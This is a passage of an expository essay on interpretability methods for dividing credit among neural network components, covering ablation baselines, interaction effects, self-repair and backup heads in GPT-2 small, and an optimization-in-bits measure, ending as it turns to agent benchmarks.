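The simplest way to remove a component is to set its output to zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does this in its main experiments but calls zero "an arbitrary value to the model", since nothing in training makes it a neutral state. In this respect a component's output is more like a genotype, which has no natural zero, than like fertilizer, which does. Other researchers replace the output with its average, or with the component's output on a different input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) uses whichever constant harms the network's performance least.

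*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a component's output into its average and its deviation from that average on the current input. Replacing the output with zero removes both parts, while replacing it with the average removes only the deviation, so the two replacements measure different effects.

Suppose a network's score for the correct answer is the sum of the outputs of two components, A and B. On the current input, A outputs 9 and B outputs 4. The table shows how far the score falls when we replace one of them and leave the other unchanged.

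| Replacement | Fall from replacing A | Fall from replacing B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 9 | 4 |
| Average output (8 for A, 0 for B) | 1 | 4 |
| Output on input X (2 for A, 1 for B) | 7 | 3 |
| Output on input Y (10 for A, −3 for B) | −1 | 7 |

A is the more important component in the first and third rows, and B in the others. The components don't interact, so the disagreement comes only from the contrast. A rule for dividing the surplus, such as the Shapley value, would not help, because the surplus is zero.

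Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves a general version for outputs that are simple sums. Swapping in a component's output from another input changes the result by the difference between the component's two outputs, whereas deleting the component changes the result by its whole output on the current input. Neither change limits the size of the other. For example, suppose a network answers yes when the sum of two components is positive and no when it is negative. On one question both components output −0.5, so the answer is no, and on another both output 1, so the answer is yes. If we swap either component's output from the second question into the first, the sum becomes 0.5 and the answer changes to yes. If we instead delete either component on the first question, the sum becomes −0.5 and the answer stays no. A researcher who only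 swapped outputs would conclude that each component controls the answer, while one who only deleted them would conclude that each is dispensable.

Rankings also flip in real language models. In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) compared the two methods on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using prompts that ask for a fact. They divided the model into 24 groups of components, and one of the earliest groups ranked ninth when they replaced its output with zero but first when they swapped in its output from another prompt. In one case, the model had correctly completed a sentence about who owns Yahoo! Tech. After they swapped in the group's output from a prompt about the Cologne Carnival, the right answer fell from the model's top prediction to its 95th.

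Their index for swapping is the average squared change in the model's score, divided by twice the variance of the score across prompts. This is almost the same formula as the counterfactual heritability of Lei and colleagues, with another prompt's activation in place of another person's genotype. Like heritability, the index depends on the population, which here is a set of prompts. When the two prompts were about different subjects and different relations, the index for the early group was 0.214. When they were about the same relation, such as citizenship, it fell to 0.081. Guo and colleagues therefore describe their labels as true of a component only under a given task and set of interventions.

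### The residual stream as a common currency

Sober's question about how much each cause contributed doesn't require a contrast, but it has an answer only if the causes work through a common currency, a shared quantity whose total alone determines the outcome. Organisms don't meet this condition, as far as anyone knows, but it looks as though transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, might.

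A transformer divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers called the *residual stream*. Each of the network's many layers has two kinds of component. Attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and a block of neurons called an MLP processes each token's list separately. Every component takes the current stream as input and adds its output to it, so the final stream is the sum of the original representation of the text and everything the components added. The network then converts the final stream into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token.

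Each addition therefore raises or lowers a given token's score by a definite amount. These contributions are like the bricks in Lewontin's wall or Sober's height particles. They are intrinsic, since we can read all of them from a single run without ablating anything or looking at other prompts. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) writes the predicted token's score as an exact sum of the contributions from individual neurons and small parts of attention heads.

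Even so, percentages cause trouble, as they did with Mill's opposing forces, because the pushes have different signs. Across the 18 models Oskin studied, the pushes against the predicted token were typically seven times as large as the net push in its favour. If the pushes for a token add up to 8 and those against it to 7, a component that pushes for it by 2 supplies 200% of the net push but only 13% of all the pushing. Oskin found that between 3,000 and 200,000 components were behind one prediction when each push was counted as a fraction of the total pushing, but only dozens when the same pushes were counted as fractions of the net.

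A component's push also isn't the same as its removal effect. One reason is normalization, which rescales the stream to a standard size before each component uses it and again before the final scores. Suppose a stream has two numbers. A adds 3 to the first, B adds 4 to the second, and the network divides both by the stream's length, √(3² + 4²) = 5. If the score is the rescaled first number, it is 3/5. B's push on the score is zero, but removing B reduces the length to 3 and raises the score to 1. At the very end of a transformer, rescaling affects all the tokens' scores alike, so it changes the model's confidence but not which token scores highest. Earlier in the network, it can change what later components add.

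The other reason is that later layers respond to what earlier layers have added. If we remove a component from the third layer, the components in later layers receive a different stream and make different additions. This is similar to the competitive bricklayers, each of whom would have laid fewer bricks without the other.

Khemais analyzes an attention head and the MLP that follows it in the same layer. Removing the head changes the MLP's output, so adding up the separate effects gives the wrong total. Removing only the MLP causes no such error within the layer, because the head runs first. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that, in general, a component and the routes around it have no surplus if everything downstream responds additively to their changes.

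A transformer meets the common-currency condition at its last step, where the components' additions determine the final scores only through their total. It doesn't meet the condition over the whole computation, because an early component also affects the output by changing what later components add, and counting only its own additions leaves out that effect.

### A linear accounting graph

One response is to pass the credit back through the network, as *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) does. The method starts with each component's direct contribution to the output, then divides that component's credit among the earlier components whose additions it used. It repeats this until all the credit reaches the input text.

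A procedure called UNPACK makes the division possible by holding three things at their values from the actual run: how much attention each head paid to each token, how active each neuron was, and the scale used in normalization. With these fixed, the output is a sum of contributions along paths through the network, and no surpluses are left to divide. UNPACK needs only one run, with no ablation and no other prompt.

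The results are good evidence that the graph follows real connections. In models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the graph's connection strengths ranked components in a similar order to the damage from cutting their links to later layers (the rank correlations within layers were between 0.72 and 0.96). The graph also recovered three connections that earlier researchers had found by intervening on GPT-2 small. These connections help the model complete a sentence that names two people, then repeats one name and says that person gave something to the other, whose name the model has to supply.

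But a good ranking doesn't establish that the numbers are shares of the outcome. The amount an attention head takes from another token depends on the product of two quantities, a query from the current token and a key from the other one. Neither has any effect without the other, as with the mixer and the bricklayer. UNPACK follows the query, the key and the information taken from the other token, and gives each a third of the credit, an equal split like the one for workers with lung cancer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method involves choices beyond its two main assumptions, and report that the results were stable under the alternatives they tried.

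Another choice is whether to limit credit when contributions cancel. Suppose a neuron passes on its input if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. A supplies 3 and B supplies −2, so the neuron outputs 1. In proportion to what they supplied, A gets 300% of the credit and B gets −200%. Yet removing A would lower the output by only 1, because the neuron would switch off. Credit this large would grow at every step back through the network, so UNPACK limits it. Under its limit, A gets 75% and B gets −50%, which leaves three quarters of the neuron's credit undistributed.

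Chen and colleagues say that they measure what components contributed to the actual computation, not what would happen under an intervention. Their results show the difference. Components in the first layer received a lot of credit on every prompt, whether or not a name was repeated. The components known to matter for the task appeared in the graph much less often when no name was repeated. Researchers still had to compare prompts to distinguish the two groups.

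Component A in the earlier example behaves like that first layer. It outputs 9 on the present input and 8 on average, so most of its push doesn't depend on the question. If an engineer rewrote the network so that A output 8 less on every input and a fixed term in the sum added the 8 back, every score would stay the same, but A's push would fall from 9 to 1. UNPACK leaves such fixed terms out of its accounts. The count of pushes depends on how a network is wired, so two networks that give identical answers can have different counts.

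### Whether a share adds anything to the table

A Shapley value is an average of differences between entries in the response table, so it can't contain more information than the table and usually contains much less. Ghorbani and Zou say their formula takes into account interactions such as that between two neurons that help if both are present or both are absent, but do harm if only one is present. If performance is 1 in the two good cases and 0 in the two bad ones, each neuron lowers performance by 1 when added first and raises it by 1 when added second. Both Shapley values are therefore zero, the same as for a neuron that does nothing, although ablating either neuron alone lowers the network's performance from 1 to 0.

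Dixit and colleagues accept that individual values can't show when one neuron depends on another or duplicates it, and they recommend analysing pairs as well. They add that the values show what each unit does but not how. Fakhar and Hilgetag likewise used Shapley values to decide where to look, which led them to the loop and the input from neuron −4. They then watched the neurons' activity to find out why the player froze, and their explanation doesn't use the values.

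Shares are more useful when nobody can obtain the whole table, which is usually the case. A list of 256 numbers is a practical summary of 10⁷⁷ entries if researchers can use it to find the experts that matter, and the tests on Mixtral and Inception-v3 suggest that they can. The Shapley value is an odd summary for this purpose, though, because it gives as much weight to settings with most of the network missing as to settings with nearly all of it intact. Ghorbani and Zou point out that a network with too many filters removed performs so badly that adding one more makes almost no difference, so they save computing time by counting those differences as zero.

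The older method of Aharonov-Barki and colleagues rests on a stronger claim, that its ten numbers and one curve predict every entry in the table. For their hand-built network, the predictions were very nearly right. When the method works this well, it also predicts the results of ablations that nobody has tried, which the 64 measured entries don't show. The curve never falls as the total rises, so the method can't work for the pair of neurons that help only when both are present or both are absent. Researchers can check whether it works for a given network by running further ablations.

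Shapley values don't provide such a curve. The sum of 50 experts' values predicts the effect of removing all 50 only if their effects are additive. An engineer who wants to make Mixtral smaller can use the values to choose which experts to try removing, but has to run the model without them to measure how much accuracy it loses.

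## Measured interactions among transformer components

Indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence about two people mentioned in the previous section, is the task on which researchers have most thoroughly checked whether the effects of a transformer's components add up. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a language model should continue with "Mary". Researchers measure performance by the *answer margin*, the model's score (logit) for the right name minus its score for the other name.

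In 2023 Kevin Wang and colleagues worked out how GPT-2 small does the task. Their circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Nine heads in the first seven layers detect that one name occurs twice and pass on its position. Four *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for the subject, here John) use this information to make later heads attend less to the repeated name. Three *name movers* attend to the other name and raise its score, and two *negative name movers* lower it. The last eight are *backup name movers*, which the researchers found by removing the three name movers together and looking for other heads that then noticeably affected the answer.

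GPT-2 small, released in 2019 with 124 million parameters, is old and tiny compared with current models. Vaidyanathan and colleagues still chose it in 2026 because its circuit is the nearest thing to a known answer in a realistic language model. The 2023 researchers traced the circuit by hand, gave each head a role, and removed groups of heads as well as single ones, so others can check a new method against independently established roles.

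### Removing heads together

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed heads from GPT-2 small by setting their outputs to zero. Across four samples of 96 prompts, the intact model's average margin was 2.57. The table shows how far the margin fell.

| Heads removed | Sum of the falls from removing each head alone | Fall from removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
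| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing either group alone reduces the margin by about 11%, and removing both reduces it by 51%. Testing the heads one at a time would suggest a drop of 0.67, but the actual drop is nearly twice that.

The surplus is easier to see if we treat each group as a single cause. With both groups missing, the margin is 1.27. Restoring the name movers alone raises it by 1.00, restoring the backups alone by 1.02, and restoring both by 1.30. The surplus is therefore 1.30 − 1.00 − 1.02 = −0.72. The two groups' contributions overlap, like those of the two dressings that supply the same nutrient to a plant.

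Gong and colleagues also measured each group's push on the final scores, so we can compare four ways of crediting the two groups.

| | Name movers | Backups |
|---|---|---|
| Push on the margin in the intact model | 2.52 | 0.57 |
| Solo effect | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Removal effect | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Shapley value | 0.64 | 0.66 |

The name movers' pushes total more than four times those of the backups, but the two groups are about equal by every measure based on removal.

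The measures disagree because other heads change what they add when the name movers are removed. The backups' push rises from 0.57 to 1.68. The push of the other 133 heads goes from −0.77 to +0.39, a slightly larger change, so the eight official backups account for only about half of the compensation. Gong and colleagues checked that the backups' response matters by removing the name movers while holding the backups at their normal outputs. The margin fell by a further 0.57.

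Researchers call this kind of compensation *self-repair*. The name suggests a purpose, but nobody trained GPT-2 small to survive the loss of its heads.

### Why a backup can look irrelevant

Gong and colleagues prove that a backup can be impossible to tell from a useless component as long as the network is intact. Their construction amounts to a network whose score for the right answer is

score = q + (1 − q)b

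where q is 1 if the primary component is in place and 0 if it is not, and b is the same for the backup. A third component, n, is active but has no effect on the score.

While the primary is in place, the score is 1 whatever the backup does, so removing the backup or slightly changing its activity has no effect. The same is true of n. If the backup and n are equally active, they therefore match on activity, sensitivity of the output, and effect of removal, the three things the usual methods measure. Once the primary is removed, removing the backup takes the score from 1 to 0, while removing n still changes nothing.

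Multiplying out the formula gives q + b − qb, which stays the same if q and b are swapped. Here either cause is enough. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so removal experiments can't show which is the backup. In GPT-2 small, the labels "primary" and "backup" make sense because the name movers have a much larger direct effect on the output in the intact model.

The proof covers only what researchers can learn by examining components one at a time. Relations between components can reveal a backup without ablation. In GPT-2 small, the backup heads attend to the correct name 5.8 times as strongly as other heads, and their activity tends to vary with the name movers' activity.

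Gong and colleagues propose measuring the effect of removing each head before and after removing the primary heads, then ranking the heads by how much that effect grows. A randomly chosen documented backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best standard score computed on the intact model. Ranking heads by how closely their activity follows that of the name movers does almost as well as the new method, at 93%.

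Once a set of heads has been removed, the effect of removing another head grows by the sum of all its interactions with heads in that set. With three name movers, each candidate has seven such interactions: three with one name mover, three with two, and one with all three. Two removals per candidate give the sum of these interactions but not their individual values. Researchers also have to know which heads to remove first. When Gong and colleagues started from other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the backups ranked above other heads only 40% of the time, which is worse than chance.

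### The interaction inside the usual score

The standard way to score one component is *activation patching*, which replaces its output on one prompt with its output on another. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of prompts. In each pair, the clean prompt repeats a name, as in the example about Mary and John. The corrupted prompt has the same wording but three distinct names, so it has no right answer. For each head, they compared four runs of the model. Y denotes the answer margin.

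- usual score = Y(clean) − Y(clean, with the head's output from the corrupted prompt)
- pure effect = Y(corrupted, with the head's output from the clean prompt) − Y(corrupted)

They prove that

usual score = pure effect + interaction

where the interaction is Y(clean) + Y(corrupted) minus the margins of the two mixed runs.

The two causes here are the head's output and everything else that changes between the two prompts. The usual score is the head's removal effect, which is *a* + *s* in the plant example. The pure effect is the head's solo effect, *a*, and the interaction is the surplus, *s*.

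The table gives the averages for five heads. L9H9 is head 9 in layer 9, counting both from zero. An *induction head* looks for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what came after it.

| Head | Role | Pure effect | Interaction | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
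| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

L9H9 has the largest pure effect of all 144 heads, but its interaction cancels 89% of that effect, and it ranks twelfth by the usual score. L9H6 ranks second by pure effect but 142nd by the usual score. A researcher who kept only the heads with high usual scores would discard L9H6, a name mover, as harmful.

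Ranking by the pure effect leads to the opposite mistake. The nine heads that detect the repeated name all rank in the top 26 by the usual score, but only L5H5 does by the pure effect, in 19th place. These heads have almost no solo effect because the corrupted prompt contains no repeated name. Putting L5H5's clean output into that run has little effect because the heads that would normally use it get conflicting information from the rest of the model.

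L9H9 can raise the margin by 2.575 in a model that lacks the answer, while removing it from a working model lowers the margin by 0.294. No single score shows both effects. Splitting each interaction equally, for example, would give L9H9 a score of 1.43 and L5H5 a score of 0.55.

These are averages over 1,000 prompt pairs. For 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the standard deviation of the pure effect across pairs is larger than the average effect.

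### More damage from removing fewer heads

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also patched whole groups of heads. Ablating the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the margin by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating all the heads had the smaller effect on 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so the difference was not an artifact of averaging.

The other 118 heads explain the gap. Ablating them lowers the margin by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is already ablated, so they help in the first case and push towards the wrong name in the second. Dividing each group's removal effect by the effect of removing all the heads would attribute 129% of the total effect to the circuit and 39% to the other heads. In epidemiology, the attributable fractions for smoking and asbestos also add up to more than 100%.

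Researchers often test whether they have found the right circuit by ablating everything outside it and checking that the behaviour survives. The 118 heads would score 1.44 on this test, a score that reflects their effect only while the circuit is working.

### When the interaction vanishes

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the size of a head's interaction is at most the product of three quantities: how much the head's output changes between the two prompts, how much everything it is added to changes, and how sharply the later layers' response curves.

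Their measurements fit this. They ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by the usual score and by the pure effect, and calculated the rank correlation between the two lists, which is 1 if the order is identical. The correlation was 0.996 for a grammar task where the prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. For the names task it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it used three new names. It was 0.603 on a test of gender bias and 0.513 on a task about dates. Some larger models gave lower correlations, such as 0.15 for the names task in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for the dates task in GPT-2 XL.

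Researchers can nearly eliminate the interaction by comparing prompts that are almost the same, but they may miss the components they were looking for. Swapping the two names leaves a repeated name in both prompts, and the four induction heads then drop out of the top 26 by the usual score. One of them, L5H5, ranked second when the comparison prompt used three new names. Lewontin similarly objected that ANOVA will show little interaction in a population living in a narrow range of environments.

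The interaction is also absent from many artificial networks that researchers use to test their methods. Tracr turns simple code into a working transformer, so researchers know what each part does. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no interaction larger than 0.00001 in 99 of 129 Tracr networks. Tracr keeps each variable separate and lets each step read only the variables it needs, so effects mostly add. A method that passes its tests on these networks could still fail on a trained network.

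### Which heads are backups

Gong and colleagues treat the eight documented backups as one reserve that becomes active when the name movers are removed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues instead measured each backup separately, before and after ablating the three name movers. The table shows how far the margin falls when they ablate each backup.

| Backup head | Name movers in place | Name movers ablated |
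|---|---|---|
| L10H10 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| L10H1 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| L9H0 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| L10H6 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| L9H7 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| L10H2 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| L11H9 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| L11H2 | −0.36 | 0.24 |

Only the first four heads behave like name movers, attending to the right name and raising its score. Three of them have almost the same effect in both columns, so they contribute little as backups. L10H2 and L11H2 account for about 80% of the growth. L11H2 does harm in the intact model and helps only after the name movers are gone.

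The methods also differ, because one team sets outputs to zero and the other replaces them with outputs from the corrupted prompt. This may not be the main reason for the disagreement, because Gong and colleagues' ranking worked at least as well when they repeated it with three other replacement values. They also measure changes in the scores of all possible next words, not only the margin between two names.

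The results are compatible if the whole group responds but a few members account for most of the response. Only four of the eight documented backups are among the first eight heads in the ranking by Gong and colleagues. The backup label is loosely defined, because the 2023 researchers set a 2% threshold for the effect on the margin after removing the name movers and called their selection arbitrary.

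### Backups or counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, think that compensating components always oppose the main signal in proportion to its strength, and that removing the signal removes the opposition. In their view, these components do not switch on in response to an ablation.

Suppose a main component adds 4 to the margin, and a *counterweight* subtracts half of whatever the main component adds. The margin is 4 − 2 = 2. If we remove the main component, the counterweight also contributes 0, so the margin falls by only 2, to 0. No other component becomes active to make up for the loss, though a researcher who knew that the main component added 4 might conclude that one had.

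To test this, the researchers had models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from four families judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict. The researchers varied the signal in these core neurons from its normal value to the value it would have for the opposite verdict, and measured how much each of 81 later units contributed to the right answer. For 68 units, the contribution changed linearly with the signal; 52 of them counteracted the signal and 16 reinforced it. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the contributions at two strengths in between, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model.

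In a version of the test on the names circuit in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

Some of the measurements by Gong and colleagues support this account. When they weakened the name movers by 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, the backups' output grew by 3.8%, 7.7%, 11.4% and 15.0%. The growth is almost exactly proportional to the weakening, with no sign of a threshold. The head L11H2 also fits, since it opposes the right answer while the name movers work and supports it once they are removed. But a head that only stopped opposing the right answer would end up with zero effect, so L11H2 must also have some support of its own for that answer, which the straight-line law allows.

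Every step in the counterweight example is linear, yet the removal effects don't add up. Removing the main component lowers the outcome by 2, and removing the counterweight raises it by 2. These effects sum to zero, but removing both components lowers the outcome by 2. Components can interact merely because one takes another's output as input. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found this kind of interaction between the four S-inhibition heads and the nine heads that supply them with information. In all 36 pairs, each head matters less once the other is removed.

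### Larger models

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured how self-repair on the names task changes with model size. They used six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order. They chose which heads to remove using 1,000 prompts and set aside another 2,000 for testing.

Their accounting starts from the push that the removed heads supplied and subtracts whatever the rest of the network gives back:

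fall in margin = lost push − released suppression − backup response − change in normalization

*Released suppression* is the weakening of heads that normally lower the score of the likely answer, such as the negative name movers. In GPT-2 XL, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, removing the ten strongest heads that retrieve the name caused 0.97 logits of repair. Of this, 0.32 came from released suppression, 0.51 from other heads and MLPs, and the rest from normalization.

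To compare models fairly, Gupta and colleagues looked at the point where each had lost a push of 0.5. The smallest Pythia model repaired all of it, and its margin ended slightly above normal. In the largest model, 0.38 of the 0.5 was not repaired. The smallest model had much more suppression to release, about 1.1 logits compared with 0.2 in the largest.

This matters for people who shrink models by storing the weights less precisely. Coarsely rounding the weights of ten heads in the smallest model reduced the heads' push by 1.70 but the margin by only 0.54. Compressing a larger model in the same way could do more damage than this result suggests.

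These studies do not establish that interactions shrink as models grow. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found lower rank correlations in some larger models, which suggests the opposite. Those correlations cover every head and both signs of interaction, while the repair figures cover only the response to losing one kind of head. The largest model in these studies has 12 billion parameters.

Other evidence from larger models is weaker. Gong and colleagues applied their method to eight models outside the GPT-2 family, up to 8 billion parameters, on a task of repeating random sequences. They removed each model's four main induction heads and then ten more that their method chose. Removing those ten did 1.9 to 22 times as much damage as removing ten random heads. This shows that the chosen heads matter, but a head can matter without interacting with anything. In three of the eight models, ranking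 the heads by single removals produced a more damaging set.

A group of heads can also matter more than its best-known members. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, used the weights of GPT-2 small to sort its heads into communities that are well placed to pass information to one another. One community of 30 heads included all five of the model's known induction heads. In tests on 32 prompts, freezing all 30 at their average outputs destroyed 94.7% of the model's ability to copy a repeated random sequence. Freezing only the five known heads destroyed 60.8%, and freezing random sets of 30 heads from the same layers destroyed a median of 1.9%. Wang describes the other 25 heads as redundant machinery, nearly inert individually. That is plausible, but calculating the size of the interaction would also require the effect of freezing the 25 heads without the five.

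### Heads and MLPs

Attention heads also interact with MLPs. Khemais (2026) looked for such interactions in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, again on the names task, in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*. For each of five pairs of names, a search found six components that carried the answer. Three of the five sets contained both a head and an MLP. In each of these, Khemais removed one head and one MLP, separately and together. The joint effect differed from the sum of the separate effects by 12%, 33% and 7% of that sum. Three measurements are far too few to show what is typical, but they show that the interaction isn't always negligible.

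Khemais also made 1,440 measurements on small transformers trained on an artificial task, each time removing components from two or more layers. The median interaction was 0.30 logits. It had a part arising within layers (median 0.31) and a part arising between layers (median 0.59), which often cancelled. In one network, removing two heads from different layers gave a median of 3.85 for the part within layers but only 0.11 for the total. A pair of components can therefore look additive because large interactions offset each other.

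MLPs can also compensate for one another. Vaidyanathan and colleagues studied a task in which GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should choose an ending above 32. Over 1,000 prompt pairs, ablating the MLP in layer 1 lowered the score by 0.374, and ablating the one in layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the two separate drops.

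### Where effects nearly add

Some sets of components are close to additive. Gong and colleagues report that removing 11 random heads, the same number as the name movers and backups, reduces performance by about the sum of the reductions from removing each head alone. They don't give exact figures for either. We should expect near-additivity if most heads have little to do with the task. In another of their tests, removing three random heads raised the margin by 0.15, so there was little effect that could interact.

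The effects of the three name movers are also nearly additive, summing to 0.30 against a joint effect of 0.28. These effects are small only because the rest of the model compensates. Once the backups are removed, the joint effect of removing the same three heads is 1.00. Additivity within a group of components therefore doesn't show whether their effects depend on anything outside the group.

Prompts that differ only slightly are the other main case. In 2020, Jesse Vig and colleagues studied gender bias by changing a single pronoun. They found that the usual score and the pure effect were almost equal for every attention head, and assumed no interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain that this worked because changing one pronoun has only a small effect on both the head's output and everything else. The assumption was reasonable for those sentences but would have failed badly for names.

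### Interactions as results

To describe each component's role separately, researchers have to account for its interactions, and the only methods guaranteed to do so require testing an unmanageable number of combinations. Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend reporting the interactions as findings instead, as epidemiologists already do. They give the example of a study of infection with the stomach bacterium *H. pylori*, in which drinking alcohol seemed to promote infection in younger people and prevent it in older ones, so an average over all ages would describe neither group.

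The same approach helps explain GPT-2 small. A large negative interaction shows that a head contributes less when the rest of the model already produces the answer. A large positive one, as for L5H5, shows that a head depends on other components working. Neither the usual score nor the pure effect shows this alone.

A single interaction value per head isn't enough to identify the head's role. The induction heads and the negative name movers both have positive interactions with the rest of the model. Removing the S-inhibition head L8H6 makes the induction heads less helpful and halves the harm done by the negative name mover L10H7. So a head with a positive interaction may depend on others either to help or to harm the model's performance.

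Ablating heads in pairs reveals more than ablating them one at a time, and testing all 10,296 pairs in GPT-2 small is feasible. But pairs can still miss part of an interaction. The effect of the backup head L10H2 grows by 0.15 when L9H9 alone is ablated and by 0.26 when all three name movers are. Testing every set of three heads would take 487,344 ablations per prompt, and measuring how L10H2 responds to losing all three name movers requires ablating all four heads together.

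## Shares of optimization

The ablation experiments on transformers divide a score on one task. Some researchers study systems that reliably bring about a particular kind of result, and ask more broadly how much of that success each part accounts for. To *optimize*, in this sense, means to push outcomes into a small set that ranks high in some order of preference. A team of builders does this when it turns a heap of materials into a house, because very few arrangements of those materials are houses.

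Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed measuring optimization in bits. The fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one that happened is the chance that a random pick would have done as well. Optimization power is the base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal of that chance, so each extra bit means the chance is half as large. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of achieving the second-best outcome out of eight. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the chance is 1/4 and the optimization power is 2 bits. If some outcomes are more likely than others without optimization, we use those probabilities, called the default distribution, instead of counting.

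Bits measure how unlikely a good result was, not how hard it was to bring about. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* describes two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing the first scores far more bits, although both take the same effort to press.

Yudkowsky's post measures a whole process and has no rule for dividing the bits among its parts. The logarithm suggests one, though. We can credit a part with

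gain in bits = log₂(chance of the target with the part ÷ chance without it)

For a whole system that always hits its target, compared with the default, this equals Yudkowsky's figure.

### Two filters

Suppose only one of eight keys opens a door, and somebody takes a key at random. Half the keys are brass and half are steel, and each metal comes in the same four shapes. One filter removes the steel keys, another removes all but one of the shapes, and the right key passes both.

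| Filters in use | Keys left | Chance of the right key | Gain in chance | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 1/8 | | |
| Metal | 4 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1 |
| Shape | 2 | 1/2 | 3/8 | 2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 7/8 | 3 |

The gains in chance from the two filters add up to 1/2, which leaves a surplus of 3/8. The gains in bits add up to 3, so there is no surplus. Removing a filter also loses as many bits as adding it gains. We can therefore credit the metal filter with a third of the optimization and the shape filter with two thirds, without a rule for dividing a surplus.

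The filters meet the repaired version of Sober's condition. Each supplies some number of bits, the bits add up, and the chance of getting the right key depends only on the total, since it is 1/8 × 2 to the power of the total bits. But the number of bits a filter supplies also depends on the mix of keys. If seven of the eight keys were brass, the metal filter would work in the same way but remove only one key and supply only 0.19 bits.

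The sum also depends on the filters being independent. Suppose both keys of the chosen shape were brass. The metal filter alone would still gain 1 bit and the shape filter alone 2 bits, but together they would gain only 2 bits, because the shape filter would leave no steel keys for the metal filter to remove.

Even for independent filters, the result depends on where we take the logarithm. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* defines the power of an action as the average number of bits over its possible outcomes. Opening the door is worth 3 bits and failing to open it is worth none, so the average is three times the chance of success. The metal filter adds 0.375 bits, the shape filter adds 1.125, and both together add 2.625, which is 1.125 more than the sum of their separate gains. This surplus disappears only when we take the logarithm of the chance of success.

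### A generator and a selector

Suppose a delivery has sixteen possible routes. A generator lists all of them and a selector picks the shortest. Without the generator, the selector gets a single route drawn at random. Without the selector, somebody picks from the list at random. The table shows the gain in bits over a random route.

| | Random pick | Selector |
|---|---|---|
| One random route | 0 | 0 |
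| Generator's list | 0 | 4 |

The chance of taking the shortest route is 1 when both parts are present and 1/16 otherwise. Both solo effects are zero, both removal effects are 4 bits, and the whole gain is surplus. Changing the scale cannot remove the surplus, because each part makes a difference only when the other is present. An equal split would credit each part with 2 bits, just as it credits the mortar mixer and the bricklayer with half a wall each.

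Measuring optimization in bits lets us divide the work among independent filters that narrow down the same options, but not between proposing options and evaluating them, because neither produces a result without the other.

A better generator can gain some bits without a selector. If there are 64 routes and the generator lists only the 16 shortest, a random pick from its list finds the best route one time in 16 instead of one time in 64, a gain of 2 bits. The selector still gains nothing alone, and the two together gain 6 bits, so the other 4 bits require both.

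These figures assume that when the generator is missing, only one route remains to choose from. If we instead replace the generator with a machine that lists 16 of the 64 routes at random, the list includes the shortest route a quarter of the time. The selector finds that route whenever it is on the list.

| | Random pick | Selector |
|---|---|---|
| Random list of sixteen | 0 | 4 |
| Generator's list of the sixteen shortest | 2 | 6 |

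The effects are now exactly additive, with 2 bits for the generator and 4 for the selector, although the generator and selector themselves have not changed. If there were only sixteen routes, the random machine would have to list all of them, so the selector would get all 4 bits and the generator none.

The selector gets credit for those 4 bits only because the contrast treats the sixteen options as background, so supplying them doesn't count as a contribution. We could also treat part of the selector's work as background. If the alternative is a rougher selector that picks one of the two shortest routes at random, replacing the good selector with it loses only 1 bit.

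### What takes the place of the missing part

People who test AI agents have to make this choice. *Agents* here are language models connected to tools and other software to carry out tasks in several steps. *AutoTuneBench* (2026) studied agents that speed up the software for running language models. One test replaced the model that proposes changes with a program that picked one of five standard changes at random, and kept everything else the same.

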